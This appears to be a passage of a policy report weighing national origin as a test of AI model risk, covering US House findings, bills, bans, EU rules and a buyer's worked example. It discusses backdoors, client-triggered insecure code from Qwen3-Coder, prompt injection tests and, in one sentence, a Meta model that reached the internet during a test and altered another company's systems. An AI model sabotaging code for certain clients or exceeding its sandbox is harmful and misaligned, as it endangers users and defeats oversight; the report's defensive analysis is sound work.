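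Still, outside attackers make origin less informative. Suppose they raise the invented starting probabilities from 2% and 0.2% to 3% and 1.2%. The foreign model's odds of having a backdoor fall from about 10 times the domestic model's to about two and a half times. The developer's country still matters, but much less than when its government was the only attacker considered.

Another worry is that people will trust domestic models without good reason. MacCarthy reports that the Trump administration's voluntary safety reviews apparently leave out open-weight models, including American ones from Meta and Reflection AI. He cites Muse Spark 1.1, a closed Meta model that reached the internet during a security test because of a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, which then would not have been reviewed. In July 2026,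 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, but Axios noted that American models had no detailed standards yet.

Supporters of extra scrutiny can reply that testing one group more doesn't require testing the other less. They also think Chinese models have mostly been the neglected ones. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* points out that UK AISI's published assessments covered only American systems until 2026. But evaluators have limited staff, so a month spent testing Kimi leaves less time for Llama. The same article estimates that $60 million a year would give CAISI enough capacity for regular testing, which would be a cheap way to ease this tradeoff.

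The last objection is that evaluators will become partisan. *How the US seeks to sideline Chinese open-source AI* (Gao and Huang, 2026) quotes Chinese researchers who call security tests a typical tactic for scaring companies away from Chinese models. The article appeared in *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, so it is not a neutral source. But it also quotes Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, who recommended directing every agency to issue "soft law that creates FUD" (fear, uncertainty and doubt). If companies think security tests are meant to create FUD, they may ignore a true warning.

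Political control can suppress bad news as well as exaggerate it. In *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a former leader of AI diplomacy at the State Department recalls seeing CAISI test DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release. The results then went unpublished for months while the Commerce Department's leaders failed to decide. Publishing every result by a fixed deadline, regardless of the model's country or the finding, would help with both problems. Joint tests with other governments would help too, especially if those governments disagreed about China.

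### Asking about the risk directly

A buyer could ask directly about the things national origin is supposed to indicate, rather than use origin as a proxy for them. The most important is legal exposure. The buyer needs to know which governments can put pressure on the people who can change the model, wherever the company has its headquarters. This still requires a judgement about countries, but it would cover an American developer's engineers in Beijing.

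Ownership can reveal foreign influence that isn't apparent from where a company is registered. Moolenaar's bill counts a company as a foreign adversary entity if people or firms from an adversary country own at least 20% of it. That would cover a Chinese-owned developer registered in Singapore. It might also cover a company whose Chinese investors have never seen its training code, so a buyer should ask what control the owners have as well as how much they own.

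Transparency and provenance have one advantage over national origin as criteria, which is that a developer can improve them. Z.ai can't change its national origin, but it could publish its training data, let outsiders verify how it produced the weights, and report safety results at launch. A developer has a reason to take these steps if buyers give credit for them, but not if buyers will reject its models regardless.

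How a company uses a model may matter more than any of these. Meinhardt and colleagues urge governments to base policy on a detailed understanding of how people deploy models. dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* argues that digital sovereignty depends on who controls software, wherever it comes from. A self-hosted model that has no tools and whose answers are checked by a person can do little damage, even if it has a backdoor. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* objects that uses change, since code written for a startup could later end up with a defence contractor. That is a good reason for the contractor to review all the code it receives, including code written by American models and by people.

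Criteria that seem neutral can also bring origin back in. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* promises a standard that any model could pass, American or foreign, but one of its measures is "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary". A model that uncritically repeated the US government's views would do well. A fairer measure would test for deference to any government. The article also predicts that no Chinese model would come close to passing, although GLM-5.2 had already resisted every public hijacking attack that CAISI tried. GLM-5.2 might well fail other parts of the standard, but it is strange to predict this before anyone has written the standard.

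### The view from Beijing, Brussels and Delhi

A Chinese official could use the same reasoning against American models. In *Geopolitical Considerations*, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, says that wide use of American open models would help the United States set global norms and could steer AI towards democratic values. Many people would welcome that, but the Chinese government could reasonably see it as a foreign power using AI for political ends.

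Tanner contrasts China's vague intelligence law with an American order that sets detailed limits on intelligence gathering, and notes that American companies have gone to court over secret demands for information. These protections make it harder for the US government to secretly compel a developer to cooperate. But the limits Tanner describes protect information about Americans, so a Chinese ministry could still start by assuming that an American model is more likely to be compromised than a Chinese one. Each government could sensibly keep the other's models off its military networks, but Brookings warns that wider bans would invite retaliation.

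A test can be unfair even if every model must pass it. *Regulate, Don't Ban* explains that in China, any developer, foreign or domestic, must satisfy the Cyberspace Administration of China's strict content controls before offering a model to the public. An American company whose model failed for accurately describing the Tiananmen Square killings would have been treated the same as Chinese companies, but it would still have a legitimate complaint.

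For European buyers, which country seems safer may depend on the risk. A European hospital might trust an American developer more than a Chinese one not to plant a backdoor. But sending patient records to an American company's service exposes them to American legal demands, and the hospital could avoid that by running Kimi, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own servers. The Atlantic Council describes a European Commission cybersecurity plan that combines stronger model testing with the use of open-source models where appropriate. For a buyer with two foreign suppliers, that combination seems more useful than choosing by country.

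India has a disputed border with China, so officials in Delhi may well worry more about a Chinese backdoor than an American one, but they also have to worry about losing access to models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) treats open-weight models as a hedge for countries that depend on foreign AI, in case the United States cuts off its closed models. If Washington also began to regulate which foreign open models its companies and allies could use, it might end up controlling access to both kinds. The paper therefore recommends that dependent countries keep lawfully obtained copies of the weights, along with the hardware to run them. In an open letter published by Microsoft (2026), American companies defend open weights partly on the grounds that such models give Americans more control over the technology they rely on. An Indian official could make the same argument for keeping a copy of Kimi,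 a Chinese open-weight model.

*Test, Standardize, Restrict* suggests bringing evaluators from India, the Netherlands, Poland and other countries into joint tests of Chinese models. An Indian evaluator would have good reason to run those tests on American models too. Neither Washington nor Beijing could easily dismiss the results as the other's propaganda.

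## How laws and buyers use national origin

Governments already use national origin to decide which models to test and what to allow on official devices. They have mostly let private companies choose their own models, and many American companies have chosen Chinese ones. Congress is considering whether to limit that choice.

### Which models governments test

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs CAISI to study advanced Chinese models and publish evaluations of them. According to NIST, CAISI must also assess how widely people use foreign AI, how American and adversary systems compare, and whether adversaries' models contain security flaws or "malign foreign influence".

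UK AISI instead chose models by cyber capability for its study of the gap between open and closed models. It says it picked GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because they were candidates to lead open-weight models in that area. Both are Chinese, but an American model would have qualified if it had been capable enough.

The two rules led both CAISI and UK AISI to GLM-5.2 in the summer of 2026, but they help answer different questions. CAISI's rule builds a record of what Chinese developers can do, which is useful to a government competing with China. CAISI can't show that a weakness is specific to Chinese models, though, unless it runs the same tests on comparable American ones. UK AISI's rule shows how soon a dangerous ability becomes available to download, whoever publishes it. It would miss a model that is mediocre at hacking but easy to hijack, even if thousands of companies used it.

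Either rule may miss the models that businesses depend on most. A company may run a small or fairly old Qwen model customised for one job, and that model is neither at the frontier nor among the best at hacking.

### Chinese models inside three American companies

The best public evidence on business use comes from a joint report that the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published on 20 November 2026. The committees opened their investigation after Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026).

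IANS reports that Airbnb's customised Qwen models handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. That threshold is low, implying a minimum total of only $125,000, but DoorDash may have spent far more on some of them. It estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most other uses almost immediately.

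According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding product, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and this became public only after an independent developer identified the base model. A customer with a strict rule against Chinese models could have broken it without knowing.

The committees accept that companies have ordinary business reasons for these choices. Their chairmen acknowledged in a July letter to DoorDash that Chinese open-weight models can offer competitive capabilities, lower costs and greater customisation (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI*, 2026). Luong similarly attributes the spread of Chinese models to permissive licences and aggressive pricing. Bot Mutiny read about the first 20 of the report's 50 pages and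 found no allegation there that any of the three companies had broken the law.

### Evidence and assertion in the House report

The committees' claims about who uses Chinese models are much better supported than their claims about what those models might do:

| Committees' claim | Main evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| American companies use Chinese open-weight models widely | Company documents and briefings; Chinese models made up 41% of a year's downloads on the leading repository | How much work the downloaded models do, and how much of it is in the United States |
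| Much of this use is hard to track | Airbnb and DoorDash paid no Chinese developer; Anysphere's base model was not public at first | How many other products have an undisclosed base |
| Beijing is spreading open models to create dependence | A State Council instruction to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence"; writing by researchers at a state academy | Whether developers publish weights for that reason or to attract customers and investors |
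| Chinese models can behave differently in ways ordinary evaluations may miss | Research on insecure code after politically sensitive prompts | Whether current models do this, and whether it has affected any of the three companies |

The House Homeland Security Committee words the last claim cautiously, writing only that the models' behaviour and security properties "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". This is equally true of American models. The report has a classified annex, which may contain stronger evidence.

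Some of the committees' other evidence concerns misuse. They describe a series of attacks on South Korean banks in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The attacks are a good reason for banks to improve their defences, but they have very little bearing on whether DoorDash should use a Chinese model to manage its orders, because the attacker was using the model as intended and the banks had not installed it.

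The committees also found Chinese military procurement records. One tender for a cyber training facility required DeepSeek, and another project called for models from four Chinese developers on a network with no internet connection. These records show that the Chinese military finds the models useful, but not that it has tampered with the versions Americans download. The second project also suggests that Chinese military buyers keep the models off the internet as a precaution, much as a careful American company would.

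Smalley reports that the chairmen expect removing Chinese models to take several years and cost taxpayers billions if the models become entrenched. DoorDash estimates that its hardest replacement would take six months, which doesn't support that forecast for today's uses. Replacement could take longer when a base model is undisclosed, because a company first has to find out that it is using a Chinese one.

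### What the committees want to change

The report makes 12 recommendations, including an American programme to develop competitive open-weight models. The committees want to keep models developed in China out of federal systems and federal contract work, with only limited waivers. They also want these models kept out of the riskiest functions in critical infrastructure. Under these proposals, Airbnb would remain free to use Qwen for customer support.

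The committees also want a standard for recording models' provenance and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. For Composer 2, the list would name both Moonshot's model and Anysphere's. This is probably their most useful proposal, because buyers need the information whatever they think of Chinese models. If researchers found a hijacking flaw in an American base model, buyers of products built on it would need the list to know whether they were affected.

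The committees' proposal to evaluate Chinese models systematically would extend CAISI's existing work. The results would be more informative if CAISI ran the same tests on American open-weight models, especially since the committees want companies to switch to them. The highest-ranked American open model came tenth in the ranking the committees consulted, behind six Chinese models, so a company that switched might lose some capability.

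### The security agencies' advisory

In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of copying American models. According to their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the companies collected billions of tokens of output from models such as Claude and GPT, often through resellers that hid where the requests came from. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew.

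Some details of the accusation are inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek copied from GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until that August. The agencies may have meant later DeepSeek models, which would explain the model names but not the dates. This doesn't refute the general accusation, but is a reason to be careful with the lists of copied models.

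The advisory's three immediate recommendations are for American AI companies, not for companies that use Chinese models. It recommends that the AI companies detect suspicious accounts, share intelligence about them, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. But if Alibaba unknowingly trained Qwen on deliberately worsened answers, an American company that downloaded Qwen could get a worse model.

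### Bills in Congress

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act was the main bill on open models then advancing in the House. Representative Gabe Evans introduced it on 27 August 2026 as H.R. 10152, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th)* (2026). A House subcommittee approved it on 1 September and sent it to the full Energy and Commerce Committee, according to Evans's office in *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026).

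The bill would direct the Commerce Department to promote American open models and publicly assess the risks of models from foreign adversaries, including data exposure, censorship and help with weapons. The department would also compare the adversaries' models with American ones on adoption, cost, capabilities and performance. The bill would not ban any model. Evans's summary does not mention a matching risk assessment of the American models, so Congress could learn that a Chinese model was easy to hijack without learning whether its American replacement was too.

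The bill defines a "qualified" open model as one that US persons develop and make available, and that doesn't come from a covered nation or an entity controlled by a covered nation. This definition is easy to apply to Qwen and gpt-oss. It is less clear how it would apply to an open model that an American company built from Qwen, because the base model isn't American.

A separate proposal from Representative Bill Huizenga would direct the government to identify Chinese and Russian entities that improperly copy American models and consider sanctions against them, according to Bloomberg's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026). It would penalise developers for their conduct, but only if they are Chinese or Russian.

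### What the White House considered

The Trump administration has come close to broader restrictions. In 2025, officials considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Others drafted supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open models or discussed an advisory discouraging their use. Colleagues who worried about holding back innovation stopped all these efforts, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026).

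The Commerce Department also considered adding several Chinese AI companies to its Entity List, which mainly restricts what Americans can export to a company. Axios describes a listing as effectively cutting off American access without a licence, but a listing doesn't by itself stop Americans from downloading published weights. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025 under its older name, Zhipu, and CAISI still downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face. A listing may still deter American buyers from using a company's models.

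Under the administration's voluntary testing framework of August 2026, developers can submit closed models for government review. This depends on developers wanting good relations with Washington, and the framework does not restrict open models after release. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said the framework was "never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen".

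### Bans already in force

Most government bans target DeepSeek in particular, and many cover only its app or hosted service. Whether they also cover downloaded weights depends on the wording:

| Rule | Who has to follow it | What it covers | Does it reach self-hosted weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, New York and Virginia, early 2025 | State agencies, on government devices and in some cases networks | DeepSeek's app | Apparently not |
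| US defence authorisation law for fiscal year 2026 | The Defense Department, and its contractors in their defence work | AI developed by DeepSeek or its parent, High-Flyer | Apparently yes, since the developer is the test |
| Australia, February 2025 | Federal government bodies | DeepSeek products, apps and web services | Unclear; "products" could include weights |
| Czech Republic, July 2025 | Public administration | DeepSeek's products, apps and services, including its API | No, if the model runs locally without contacting DeepSeek's servers |

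The Czech rule best matches the evidence on data exposure because it stops officials from sending documents to DeepSeek but lets an agency run the weights on its own machines. It doesn't protect against a backdoor in the weights, so an agency that runs them for sensitive work would still need to test the model and limit what the model can do.

The American defence rule gives more weight to hidden behaviours, but it focuses on one developer, DeepSeek. A contractor that replaced DeepSeek with Alibaba's Qwen would satisfy that part of the law, even though both companies are subject to the Chinese government. If the concern is Chinese law, it is hard to see why the rule should treat the two companies differently.

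A ban on DeepSeek's app is reasonable even if R1 is perfectly safe, because the app sends what people type to a Chinese company. But a Virginia official who can't open the app might misread the ban as a finding that R1 is unsafe.

### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act treats American and Chinese developers alike. Its rules for general-purpose models depend mainly on how open a model is and how much computing power went into training it. A developer that publishes the weights under a free and open licence can skip some of the required technical documentation, but must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

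The exemption ends for models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must then test the model, including with adversarial attacks, and report serious incidents, even if the weights are public. A common estimate of the calculations needed is:

6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

The base model of DeepSeek-R1 uses about 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a third of the threshold. A much larger model such as Kimi K3 may well exceed it.

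Computing power is also a crude proxy. A developer could train a smaller model specifically to hack and stay under the threshold, although the European Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds. But unlike a rule based on national origin, the threshold applies equally to two models trained in the same way. It is closer to the single standard for all models that Just Security proposed for the United States, though the EU does not require every model to pass a government test before sale.

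*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) reports that Alibaba resumed publishing the weights of its "Max" models with Qwen 3.8, but sought a share of revenue from companies that host them for others. A licence with that condition may not count as free and open under the AI Act. If it doesn't, Alibaba would lose the exemption, and so would an American developer with the same terms.

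### China's controls on its own models

China regulates public AI services more closely than model downloads. A developer that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public must pass a security assessment, register the chatbot with the authorities, and follow the state's content rules. In *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, Wang (2026) argues that these controls become part of the models and spread when people abroad adopt them.

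The Chinese government could stop companies from publishing weights, but so far it has let them continue. Webster infers that officials did not see DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. He doubts that they fear dissidents using open models, because reaching many people in China means using platforms that already check identities and monitor what users write. He thinks a serious cyberattack or a demonstration of biological misuse would be more likely to change their minds.

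In July 2026, three people told Reuters that China's Ministry of Commerce had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Two of them said the talks covered both closed and more open models. Any limits might apply only to future models. Moonshot and Z.ai published powerful new weights within two months of that report, so the talks had not stopped open releases by the end of August.

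A group of Chinese legal experts had proposed a more detailed scheme in May. Developers would only have to register basic open-source tools, but more advanced technology would need a security review. The government would keep the most sensitive models from public release or limit them to domestic use. This resembles DeepSeek's release tiers, except that the state would decide and the user's location would matter.

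The United States has also restricted access to models by the user's nationality. In June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The government later lifted the controls on Fable.

Downloading a model's weights gives only partial protection against such restrictions. If Beijing closed off future Qwen releases, Airbnb could keep running the version it has, but it would get no more security fixes from Alibaba.

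### A buyer's choice for customer support

Suppose an American travel company is choosing between a Qwen model and gpt-oss to answer customers, and will run either one on its own servers in the United States. Customer data would stay on those servers in both cases, so data exposure gives the company almost no reason to prefer gpt-oss.

The company should test both models on its own past conversations, in every language its customers use. It should run each model as it would in service, with the same filters and compression. Some test messages should contain planted instructions, such as a request to reveal another guest's address. A travel company also has reason to ask about Taiwan in Chinese, because an answer that offends a host could hurt its business.

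A model that makes no serious mistakes in 1,000 test conversations could still have a true error rate of about 0.3%. At Airbnb's volume of 80,000 exchanges a day, that would mean about 240 serious mistakes a day.

The company therefore needs to limit the damage a mistake can do. The model should have access to only the current customer's booking, and ordinary software should check every refund against a fixed limit. The server should block all outside connections except those the job requires.

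Provenance checks for this job are fairly simple. The company should download the weights from the developer's official page, check the hash and choose a file format that can't hold code. It should also read the licence, because the House committees report that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. If the company prefers a derivative model, it needs to know who made it and what they changed.

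After that, the buyer should choose the model with the better test results. Suppose Qwen resolves 80% of cases without help from staff and gpt-oss resolves 74%. For a company with 10,000 cases a day, choosing gpt-oss would mean 600 more cases a day for its staff. Avoiding a small chance of a hidden behaviour probably doesn't justify that extra work when the model can't do much harm. If the two models perform about equally, origin is a reasonable tiebreaker.

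### The same choice for critical code

Now suppose the company writes control software for electricity substations and wants a model to help its programmers. One subtle flaw in the software could cause a blackout, and the model has many chances to introduce such a flaw.

The tests have to look for small differences that depend on the customer. The company could give each model the same coding tasks and change only the client's name, as researchers did when they found that Qwen3-Coder wrote more hackable code for a US defence contractor. If 20% of a model's programs are normally flawed and a particular client raises that by 19%, to 23.8%, the company would need about 1,850 programs per client for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

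An easier precaution is to keep clients' names out of the prompts. This doesn't help if the code itself reveals the client, but it removes the most obvious trigger. The model should also work on a temporary machine with no internet access, no passwords and only the files it needs. It should never be able to put code into the live system. Security software should scan every change, and then someone who understands the system has to review it.

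The company should insist on the developer's original weights, or on a derivative whose changes it can verify, and run a backdoor scanner on the exact file it will use. It should repeat the tests for every new version. These steps would not rule out a backdoor that Alibaba built in from the start. Neither Alibaba nor OpenAI has published its training data, which might help reveal one.

Origin can reasonably change the decision here. If gpt-oss does the job nearly as well, the company should choose it, because it avoids whatever extra risk comes from Beijing's power over Alibaba. If gpt-oss makes many more ordinary mistakes, switching to it could leave the substations less safe. The company should then consider a third model, or have people write the most sensitive code.

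| Approach to origin | Customer support | Critical code |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | The model with the better test results | The model with the better test results, under strict review |
| Require more evidence for Chinese models | Usually the same choice, since the model can do little harm | gpt-oss, unless it is much worse |
| House committees' proposal | Qwen allowed, except in federal work | Qwen barred if the work counts as a high-risk function |

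If the travel company won a federal contract, the proposed bar might require it to replace its support model, a well-tested Qwen model that only answers questions about hotel bookings, unless it got a waiver. For the substation software, the bar would often lead to the choice a cautious company would make anyway. But the company would still need to review whether gpt-oss was good enough, and a manager who treated an American model as pre-approved might skip that review.

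The company also has to check the tools its programmers already use. If it rejected Qwen but its programmers wrote the same software in Cursor with Composer 2, they would still be using a model built on a Chinese base model.
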